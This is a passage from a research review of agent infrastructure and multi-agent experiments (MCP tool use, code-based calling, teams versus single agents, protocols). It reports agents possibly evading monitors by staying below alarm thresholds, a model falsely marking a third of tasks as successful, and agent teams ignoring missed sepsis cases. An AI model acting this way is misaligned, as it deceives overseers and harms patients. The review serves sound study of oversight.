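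Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as people organizing, striking, passing laws and refusing to use a technology. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But they don't estimate how strong it would be, and Jedlička's historical examples can't settle that either. Protocols mostly make agents easier to adopt. A law that requires a human judge would still keep agents out of the court, however easily they could connect to it.

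### Signs to watch for

Tomašev and colleagues would watch for patchwork AGI by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also look for stable, busy sub-networks of agents, which could be turning into an "intelligence core." Agents running a payroll system might form a similar sub-network, so a monitor would need to know what the agents were doing as well as how often they communicated. That is difficult to find out when A2A hides each agent's workings and the records belong to many companies. Agents might also learn to stay just below a known alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some thresholds secret.

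Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence instead, through AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. Payment systems could help measure unsupervised spending. For example, AP2's signed mandates could separate purchases that a user approved in person from those that an agent completed alone, but they would not cover spending through other systems. Measures of influence and capability could also disagree, since agents could take over most of a company's purchasing without being able to do anything new.

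### Insulated markets and deliberate friction

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents trade inside controlled markets, separate from the open internet and the financial system. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect outside. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking a high-risk job, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if transactions between agents surged.

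Insulating a market of agents is difficult because agents are valuable for their effects on the outside world, and every channel that allows those effects could also let harm out. Agents with thorough safety checks would be slower and more expensive, so they could lose business to careless ones unless buyers paid extra for certified safety. Current infrastructure is also becoming more open, as ARD and x402 make it easier for agents to find and pay strangers. An insulated market would have to offer something better than this open infrastructure, or governments would have to make agents use it.

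Some of the proposed friction is very broad, such as a tax on every message. At a tenth of a cent per message, a million probing requests would cost an agent $1,000, which would discourage spam. But the tax would also add two cents to a purchase that took 20 messages, doubling the price of a two-cent query. A rich and dangerous group of agents could still pay it. A narrower measure would require agents that run code to go through a monitored gateway when they call agents that hold data.

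All friction also delays AI's benefits. Someone who goes without an AI tutor because connecting agents is expensive is worse off. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI to offer tutoring and therapy on a scale that people can't match, and to make public services more efficient. They acknowledge that limits on AI sacrifice value, and that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies will try to evade it. Countries that accept the limits may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

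Friction could make the risks worse. A toll on dealings between companies would give large companies a reason to keep their agents' work in-house, where a market's monitors couldn't see it. Tomašev and colleagues also think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and regulate the messages between agents. If friction held back networks while laboratories kept improving their models, general capability might arrive in a single system, without that advantage. The central authority that imposed the friction would also be a target, because whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards.

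These costs are easiest to justify where a mistake would be large and hard to reverse. A $3 human review adds almost nothing to the cost of a $50,000 transfer, but it would make two-cent purchases uneconomical. Such checks could prevent some disasters, but they would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which would come from many ordinary decisions to let an agent do the work.

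## Experiments that give agents standard tools

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) in effect runs a small freeze test on two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Unlike the Instruct version, the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before each action.

Both versions attempted 309 tasks in desktop software such as a word processor, a spreadsheet and a media player. They had only the screen in one condition and could also call MCP tools in the other, where the harness showed them up to 18 tools suited to the current application at each step. Both versions used the same harness, instructions and set of tools. The table gives the share of tasks they completed, averaged over five runs.

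| | Screen only | Screen and MCP tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version | 25.4% | 19.5% | −5.9 points |
| Thinking version | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 points |

Tools raised the Thinking version's score by 4.0 points and lowered the other version's by 5.9, so the Thinking version's lead grew from 5.1 points without tools to 15.0 with them. Statisticians call this 9.9-point difference an interaction, and it would be zero if tools changed both scores by the same amount. Economists would call the tools and the better model complements, because each added more to the score when the other was present.

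This result supports the claim that infrastructure multiplies the benefit of a better model, but not the claim that infrastructure matters more. Compared with the Instruct version using only the screen, switching to the Thinking version without adding tools raised the score by 5.1 points, while adding tools without changing the model lowered it by 5.9. The comparison somewhat favors the Thinking version, because it wrote six to seven times as much text and so used more computation.

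### Tools that the models seldom called

A suitable tool existed for 230 of the 309 tasks, but the Thinking version called a tool in only 55 of those (23.9%) and the Instruct version in 32. For the media player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had a suitable tool, and neither version called one.

The main result is harder to interpret because scores changed even in the four of ten task groups where neither version called any tools. The Thinking version's score on VLC rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, and the Instruct version's score on the image editor GIMP fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. When groups are weighted by their number of tasks, these four account for about 45% of the Thinking version's gain and half of the Instruct version's loss. In the other six groups, the interaction is about 6.6 points, compared with 9.9 across all ten.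 Tools and the better model still look like complements, but less strongly than in the overall figures.

The Instruct version also wrongly marked 33.0% of tasks as successful, compared with 21.7% for the Thinking version, and it never used the spreadsheet tools. Fan and colleagues suspect that without written reasoning, a model never considers whether a tool would help. They warn that the two versions differ in other ways too, so the experiment shows only an association. Switching reasoning on and off within one model would be a better test.

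Fan and colleagues trained the Thinking version with a bonus for calling tools. The share of spreadsheet tasks in which it used a tool rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on tasks outside the training set didn't improve, which suggests that forgetting to use tools wasn't its only problem. Nearly every call ran without a technical fault, yet none of 23 find-and-replace calls and none of 16 format conversions had the intended effect. The server reported success even when the search pattern matched nothing. Better infrastructure could help here. If the server returned an error when no text matched, the model could try another pattern.

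### Earlier experiments with conflicting results

The tasks and many of the tools came from *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models and one agent framework with 158 tools for seven common applications. In its best-known results, task success rates rose with the tools from 8.3% to 20.4% for OpenAI's o3, which had at most 15 steps per task, and from 40.1% to 43.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had at most 50. Because those limits differ, the table compares models at equal limits.

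| Model | At most 15 steps | At most 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% to 20.5% (+13.1) | 13.3% to 27.2% (+13.9) |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% to 20.4% (+12.1) | 12.8% to 25.2% (+12.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% to 15.8% (+4.4) | 13.9% to 14.8% (+0.9) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% to 35.3% (+5.1) | 40.1% to 43.3% (+3.2) |

Here the tools helped some models make up for weak screen skills. Gemini and o3, which were poor at using the screen, gained far more than Claude, which was good at it. Installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen but only one tool call, so a tool let o3 avoid screen work it did badly. But Qwen2.5-VL, which was poor at using both the screen and the tools, gained less than a point with 50 steps.

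These results are compatible with those of Fan and colleagues if capability includes at least two separate skills. Tools replace the skill of using a screen but complement the skill of deciding what to do and calling the right tool. If so, tools for ordinary desktop software should become less valuable as models get better at using screens, unless the tools also save enough time or money.

The experiment probably overstates what tools from a public registry would add. Jia and colleagues made 72 tools by having o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and then packaging the code that worked. They combined these with 192 existing tools, then removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task. An agent would rarely find tools so well suited to an unfamiliar job.

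*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested an agent with MCP tools and no screen. It gave 201 tasks in ten open-source applications to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and sorted the tasks by how many steps a person would need.

| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Screen only | MCP only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
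| All tasks | 201 | 70.6% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The screen-only agent outperformed the MCP-only agent on all but the longest tasks. Nearly half of the MCP-only agent's failures occurred because the servers lacked a tool for part of the task, which more infrastructure could fix. Giving the screen-only agent MCP tools made no difference on the shortest tasks but raised success on the longest by 15.5 points. A tool call can replace several clicks, which leaves fewer chances for error when a task requires more than ten correct clicks in a row. The screen-only agent could also run typed commands, so the experiment doesn't show how much MCP would add for an agent that could only click.

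*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that access to MCP tools, such as web search and Wikipedia, reduced models' accuracy by an average of 9.5% overall and 10.2% on reasoning questions. It tested six commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 4, with 30 sets of tools on questions from 25 existing datasets. With the tools, the models also had to read between 3.25 and 236.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process).

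Most of these questions needed no outside information, but the prompts told the models to use tools anyway. A search engine, for example, is little help with a logic puzzle from a law school admission test. Song and colleagues also analyzed only the runs in which a model called a tool, which would exaggerate the decline if models called tools more often on harder questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm from unnecessary tools than about the value of useful ones. Even so, GPT-4's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65% with tools.

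### Why extra tools can make an agent worse

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes cases in which individually reasonable tools make an agent less effective when combined. Suppose a team of agents can reach GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through a browser, a command line and an MCP server, and has to choose among them at every step. If one agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, and a second agent may edit the wrong one.

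Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's context. Jia and colleagues normally showed a model only the tools for the application it was using. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it used tools less often. Choosing which tools to show gets harder as a collection grows, because more of them are alike. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't reliably improve problem-solving. The search software often picked a tool that nearly fit the problem, such as a thermodynamics calculator with slightly different assumptions.

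Microsoft inspected 1,470 MCP servers in 2025 to see how common such problems might be. Most servers had four tools or fewer, though the largest had 256. It found name clashes among 775 tools, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. If two connected servers use the same tool name, some client software stops with an error, and some adds the server's name to tell the tools apart.

Long outputs can be a bigger problem than long tool lists. Microsoft had a model call 1,312 of the tools. The median output was 98 tokens, but one tool returned 557,766 on average, more than GPT-5's context could hold. Servers also returned errors without flagging them. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 results without an error flag as describing an error. Agents can recover from a failed call only if they notice it, so unflagged errors add to the work of verification.

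Microsoft recommended separate namespaces, which would prevent name clashes, and a standard way to group tools so that an agent could pick a category first. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested grouping as part of a large census of MCP tools. Agents received 100 tasks that each required several tools. Some agents saw a flat list of tools, while others saw the same tools in a tree arranged by function and discarded irrelevant branches before choosing. An agent passed a task if its answer met at least 75% of the task's requirements.

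With the original lists, which averaged about 15 tools, grouping raised the pass rate by 1 to 9 points for four models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. Tang and colleagues then tested one of these models, GPT-5.6-Luna, with random tools added to the lists.

| Tools available | Flat list | Arranged by function |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 61% | 70% |
| 30 more tools | 64% | 64% |
| 50 more tools | 54% | 66% |

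The largest gain, 12 points, is in the last row. With 30 extra tools, grouping made no difference, and the flat list did slightly better than it did with no extra tools. These figures could probably vary by several points by chance, so they don't establish that grouping becomes steadily more useful as lists grow. The gains across all four models are better evidence that grouping helps. Those gains come purely from infrastructure, since neither the models nor the tools changed, and a registry could provide the categories.

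Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when they have too many tools. According to *ComplexMCP* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined markedly once they had more than about 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 lost little accuracy. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and settings, each with a short list of relevant tools and with every available tool. The full list lowered success by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance, but it added about 16,900 tokens per task. Too many tools may therefore be becoming mainly a cost problem for strong models. That cost still matters for aggregate competence, because a fixed budget covers fewer tasks if each one uses more tokens.

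### Whether a command line or code is enough

Some developers argue that a capable model doesn't need MCP because it can type commands as a programmer does. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) presents both sides. Models were trained on millions of examples of common commands, and many command-line programs need no setup, whereas a model has to learn each MCP tool from its schema. But a command line gives an agent broad powers by default, while an MCP server exposes only the operations its owner has listed. MCP tools can also return data with labeled fields, whereas a script that counts lines of text will give the wrong total if another program adds a heading to its output.

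*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with the command line on one software task, using seven harnesses and five models. Two harnesses with no MCP support completed every run in the main test using ordinary commands. Agents with MCP tools often ignored them, and only six of 21 runs used those tools exclusively. Costs varied too much between runs to show which interface was cheaper overall, but 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs produced no completed work, compared with 2.2% for the command line.

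The choice of harness made a bigger difference. With no MCP tools attached, the five harnesses that supported MCP cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two that didn't. The harnesses differ in many other ways, so MCP support may not be the reason. The result also applies only to services that already have a good command-line program, such as those for managing code. A company that sells historical accounts may not have one.

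Other developers keep the MCP tools but change how the model calls them. In code-based calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, the harness runs it in an isolated environment, and only the final result enters the model's context. Suppose an agent needs ten years of revenue for 40 companies. With plain MCP, it must make 400 calls, and all 400 results enter the model's context. A program could make the same calls in a loop and return one table. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes this as an extension of MCP because the tools stay the same. Even if code-based calling works better, that does not show that agents could do without a shared protocol.

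In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared the two methods in November, after publishing the main hypotheses and methods of analysis. Rai gave three open-weight models, which anyone can download, 119 tasks and 42 simulated tools for jobs such as billing, messaging and inventory. Rai also tested whether it helped to tell the model the format of each tool's output, such as a list of invoices with certain fields.

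| Model | Plain MCP | Code, outputs not described | Code, outputs described | Tokens saved by code with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% | 90% |

With the descriptions, code-based calling used far fewer tokens for every model and clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron. Gemma's small gain could be chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with plain MCP. A program has to extract the right field from a result that the model hasn't seen yet, and only Qwen did this reliably without the descriptions. In this part of the infrastructure, good documentation substituted for model capability more than it amplified it. MCP tools can already include an output schema, but Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and didn't test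 the schemas that real servers provide.

Code had a larger advantage when there were more tools. Rai gave Qwen ten tasks with 200 tools, and plain MCP used about 148,000 tokens per task, compared with about 7,800 for code. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fitted in the context and plain MCP failed every task, while code completed nine of the ten. Part of the saving came from a search function included in the code-based setup, which let the model read only the tool descriptions it requested. Rai also tried having a small model choose the tools before the main model started, but this produced no confirmed improvement over code alone.

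The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. Rai also turned off the models' written reasoning, and that reasoning may be why tools were useful in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The simulated tools responded instantly. Delays in real services could favor code even more, because the model would have to wait for each plain call. But real services could also return errors or strange results that a program written in advance wouldn't handle.

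*HyperTool* (2026) found that running several tool calls as one block of code reduced execution errors from 22.5% to 8.2%. A small model, Qwen3-8B, also needed fewer turns, although it used nearly twice as many tools. But the condensed results sometimes made the agent overconfident, and it skipped checks it should have made, which can leave more mistakes undetected.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 models released up to July 2026, including the newest in these experiments. Developers have since released stronger ones. Eleven of the 14 did as well or better when they wrote a program to call tools than when they used the usual method, writing each call as a block of labeled fields. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points each. Claude Sonnet 5 produced a complete set of 100 simultaneous calls only with code, while one version of GPT-5.6 did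 so with both methods.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost between 20 and 27 points with code, because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their programs wouldn't run. Averaged over all 14 models, code was slightly worse, at 77.0% compared with 78.6%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the benefit of code depends on a model's generation. That is broadly right, but GPT-5.4-mini failed and the older, smaller GPT-5-nano didn't, so one specific weakness can matter more than general progress. The tools in this test only returned the arguments they received, so it measured whether models could write correct calls, not whether they could complete a job with the results.

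Code-based calling also complicates the freeze test, which requires the harness to stay the same. With the same model and the same 42 tools, Rai raised Qwen's success by 13.4 points by changing how the model called the tools and describing their outputs. If a freeze test allowed only plain MCP, new tools would appear to help less than if models could write programs to call them, and a catalog too large to fit in the context would appear not to help at all.

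## Experiments that compare teams of agents with a single agent

Connective infrastructure lets an agent reach other agents as well as tools. To test whether teammates help, researchers give the same tasks to a single agent and to a team, usually built from the same model. They connect the team in advance, so no agent has to search a registry or write a connector. These experiments therefore measure whether the benefits of teamwork justify the extra communication and verification, which are the kinds of work that shared protocols reduce least.

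### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. Its revised version covers 260 configurations, drawn from nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organizing the work, all with the same prompts and tools.

The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which normally had three agents doing the work. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator coordinates the other agents. In a decentralized team, the agents debate in rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents also message each other directly. The table gives average success rates.

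| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
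| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The best-known figures from this work, +80.8% and −70.0%, are relative changes. They correspond to a gain of 28 points in financial analysis and a loss of 40 points in game planning. The average relative change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A single agent went through these sources one at a time and covered less. The planning benchmark is based on Minecraft and includes tasks such as crafting a stone wall. A single agent did this in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe took one step to look up and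 every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

### What messages cost

A single agent keeps its earlier steps in its context, while agents in a team have to summarize what they know in messages to each other. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, and it usually contains less, as when Agent C left out the footnote about Acme's accounting.

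*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if every agent starts with the same information, exchanging messages cannot add any. Discussion may still help, because a model often does better with more computation, but a longer attempt by one agent might help just as much.

Messages can add information when agents hold different evidence. Suppose each of three agents sees one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. The agents need to combine all three observations, because any two reveal nothing about the answer. Messages can similarly help a team in which only one agent can read a private database. The agents still have to pass on what they know and use what they receive, and in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test of split evidence, agents did worse than random guessing among four choices.

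Messages between agents also use computation. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Per token, centralized teams had about a third as many successes as single agents, and hybrid teams a fifth. The number of turns grew roughly as team size to the power of 1.7. This is slightly slower than in the earlier team-size equation, which assumed that a team's total coordination overhead grows as the square of its size. The estimate comes from only a few small teams, so it is unreliable for large ones.

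Some of this overhead goes to checking. Kim and colleagues found that single agents overlooked needed context at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams, where an orchestrator could detect what was missing.

### Giving one agent the same budget

Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten model calls, so if their answer is better than the answer from a single call, the extra computation may explain the improvement. A fairer comparison is to run the same model five times and take the most common answer, which needs no protocol because the runs exchange no messages.

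Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed a debate experiment that also tested a single model given several attempts. Single attempts averaged 67.0% and debate 71.5%, but a simple vote over five attempts reached 74.7%. In a wider audit of nine studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several facts in sequence. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, a single agent matched or beat five team designs across three model families, except when the experimenters degraded its use of context beyond a certain point.

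Kim and colleagues also say they matched computation between single agents and teams, with a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they allowed a single agent at most ten iterations, while the three working agents in a centralized team could take up to 45 in total. If the teams did more work, that may explain part of their gain in financial analysis, and it would make their loss in game planning even more striking.

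Dividing the work makes more sense for very long tasks, because a model may become less accurate as its context fills. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the proofs that favor a single agent assume this doesn't happen. The paper cites a project that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. An agent that makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps would finish 1,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time, but would almost never finish 100,000 correctly. Splitting a task doesn't by itself prevent those mistakes, but a short subtask is easy to check and repeat.

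### How firm the 45% figure is

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Developers could use this threshold as a rule, so its statistical basis matters.

The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In cross-validation, which tests the formula on configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success (measured by R²). A simpler version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the measurements of how teams coordinated added little to the prediction.

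In the formula, adding agents has a small positive effect of 0.040, which falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation that the single agent's score rises. The effect reaches zero when the score is 0.17 standard deviations above average (0.040/0.236). Kim and colleagues convert this to a score of about 45%, but that is below the average of 46.6% they report, so the conversion must be rough. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.236 appears significant before correction, but not after correcting for having only six benchmarks, or after separately correcting for testing 19 effects at once.

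One effect remains significant after both corrections, the positive effect of the single agent's score on the success of every kind of system. This shows that tasks which suit a single agent tend to suit teams too. Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation of the ceiling, which is a different and more surprising claim.

The rule also correctly predicted whether the best of four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so one task was worth five points. The published scores show that five of the 15 correct predictions depended on a single task.

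Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. This measure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers, so the gap doesn't show that an orchestrator prevents most failures. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed.

In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with the number of tools. Its combination with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.022), so the spread of errors may do more harm where a single agent already does well, but this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The regression also could not easily separate amplification from the other differences between teams, because each kind of team had one amplification figure for all six benchmarks.

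### Whether better models gain less from teams

Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web research benchmark. The best team for each model raised the score from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two models that were weaker alone gained more than GPT-5.2, and the teams ended up almost level. Teamwork partly made up for weaker individual capability, as the calculator did in the first section. However, hybrid teams were not the best for any of the three models, although the formula had predicted that they would be for all of them.

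*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with another model playing the customer. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made changes and a third agent advised on company policy. Yang and Shi published their plan before running about 7,950 conversations.

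The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed Yang and Shi's main technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower. The rule predicted that a team would help in two phone-company cases, but using one lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 32.7% to 19.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 34.0% to 12.0%. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

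Some of the loss came from a design fault. The orchestrator wasn't given the tools' schemas, so 13% of its instructions to change the database named a tool that didn't exist, and only a quarter of the instructions were carried out exactly as written. Providing the schemas raised the share carried out exactly to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with them. Their result is therefore strong evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against teams in customer service generally.

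They also explain how chance can easily make the gain from using a team appear to shrink as the single agent improves. Suppose a single agent and a team both succeed half the time. If the single agent happens to score 40% in one test and 60% in the next, while the team scores 50% in both, the team seems to add ten points in the first test and lose ten in the second. A graph of the gain against the single agent's score would slope downward even though the true gain is zero. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's capability on the other two companies. They estimated that the gain falls by 4 points for every 10-point rise in capability, but the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point fall to a 7-point rise.

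Strong models may still benefit less from discussion. In a simple mathematical model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, each round of messages corrects some wrong agents and misleads some right ones. For example, a wrong agent might have a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60% of agents start out right, the round corrects 12% of the group and misleads 6%, so accuracy rises to 66%. If 90% start out right, it corrects 3% and misleads 9%, so accuracy falls to 84%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%.

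Better models would probably change both probabilities, for instance by recognizing sound arguments more often and giving in to bad ones less often. The break-even point would then rise as models improve, so a permanent threshold of 45% is implausible, even if team gains do tend to shrink on a fixed set of tasks. Yang and Shi cite several studies in which team gains shrank as models improved, and another in which small models couldn't collaborate at all, so teams may help models of intermediate ability most.

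The patchwork AGI argument relies on different models having complementary skills. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Mixed centralized teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model, and one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 agents scored only 17%. Mixed decentralized teams scored two points above decentralized teams that used only the stronger model. However, the agents all had the same tools and data, so the experiment did not test differences in access, which are the best reason to connect agents.

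### Changing only the protocol

In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2025) kept the model, prompts, tools and team structure fixed and changed only the protocol. They compared A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, a protocol for decentralized networks of agents. They did not include MCP.

| Measure | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
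| Document questions completed, on average | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Average time per request | 9.70 s | 9.66 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
| Answer-finding rate kept after agents crashed | 98.9% | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Security features supported, out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The first row is weak evidence that a protocol can change how many tasks a team completes. The gap between A2A and ACP is about four questions, and Du and colleagues report averages for this test without the spread between runs. They suggest that A2A's light messages suit teams that take turns under a planner. But the agents had the same model and instructions, so it would be surprising if the message format alone accounted for such a large difference.

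The differences in speed are better established. Agora's requests took 3.5 seconds longer than ACP's, but translating messages into Agora's format took only about 4 milliseconds with four workers. Most of the delay must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how each protocol's software handles sessions, queues and retries. A new release could change that, and A2A has had a major revision since the first version of this work.

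In the crash test, Du and colleagues shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and let them rejoin. A2A did best, probably because its agents could resume without repairing a long session. MCP's maintainers dropped sessions to gain the same advantage.

These results don't measure the value of having a standard, because the experiment had no team with custom connectors for comparison. Once a team is connected, the choice of protocol has clearer effects on its speed, resilience and security than on what it can do.

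### Who checks the finished product

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a team behaves as safely as the model it is made from. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders.

The instructions set two conflicting goals for the program, which should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor.

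The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 or 36 points for two versions of Claude Opus, and 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. More capable models therefore didn't reliably make safer teams, and a model's gap on one task didn't predict its gap on the other.

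Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after one part of the program, so teams tested the whole program less often. Agents that noticed missed cases were more likely to ignore them or leave them to someone else. On average across the models, the single agent's program scored 24 points higher than the team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

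Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder with the authority to change any part of the program. No protocol provides this combination by itself. In A2A, all eight coders' tasks could end as `COMPLETED` even if the combined program sent sepsis patients home.

Because the goals conflicted, missing more cases made the programs cheaper. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a team's priorities than of its competence. Srinivasan and colleagues took the tasks from work by Shen and colleagues, who had found teams of agents more effective but less aligned than single agents. Both task comparisons used only Claude models.

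### One agent for each user

In the experiments so far, each team worked for a single person or organization. On an open network, agents will often work for different people who want the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, each with a shared resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

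In the computing setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. Some teams could exchange messages and others couldn't, so comparing them is a small freeze test.

| | Team without messages | Team with messages | Single coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
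| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |

Compared with Sonnet 5 without messaging, switching to Opus 5 added 5 points, adding messaging added 10, and doing both added 28. Both the comparative and the multiplicative readings of the claim are true here, since messaging added more than the better model did, and the combined gain was larger than the sum of the two. However, having no way to communicate is an extreme starting point, and three of the 25 scenarios are missing for Opus 5. Handing everything to a single coordinator helped much more than messaging did.

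In the clinic, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. Here, by contrast, Opus 5 teams did worse with direct messages, succeeding 69.5% of the time compared with 81.0% without them. Agents in both conditions could read shared patient notes, so they already had a way to pass on information.

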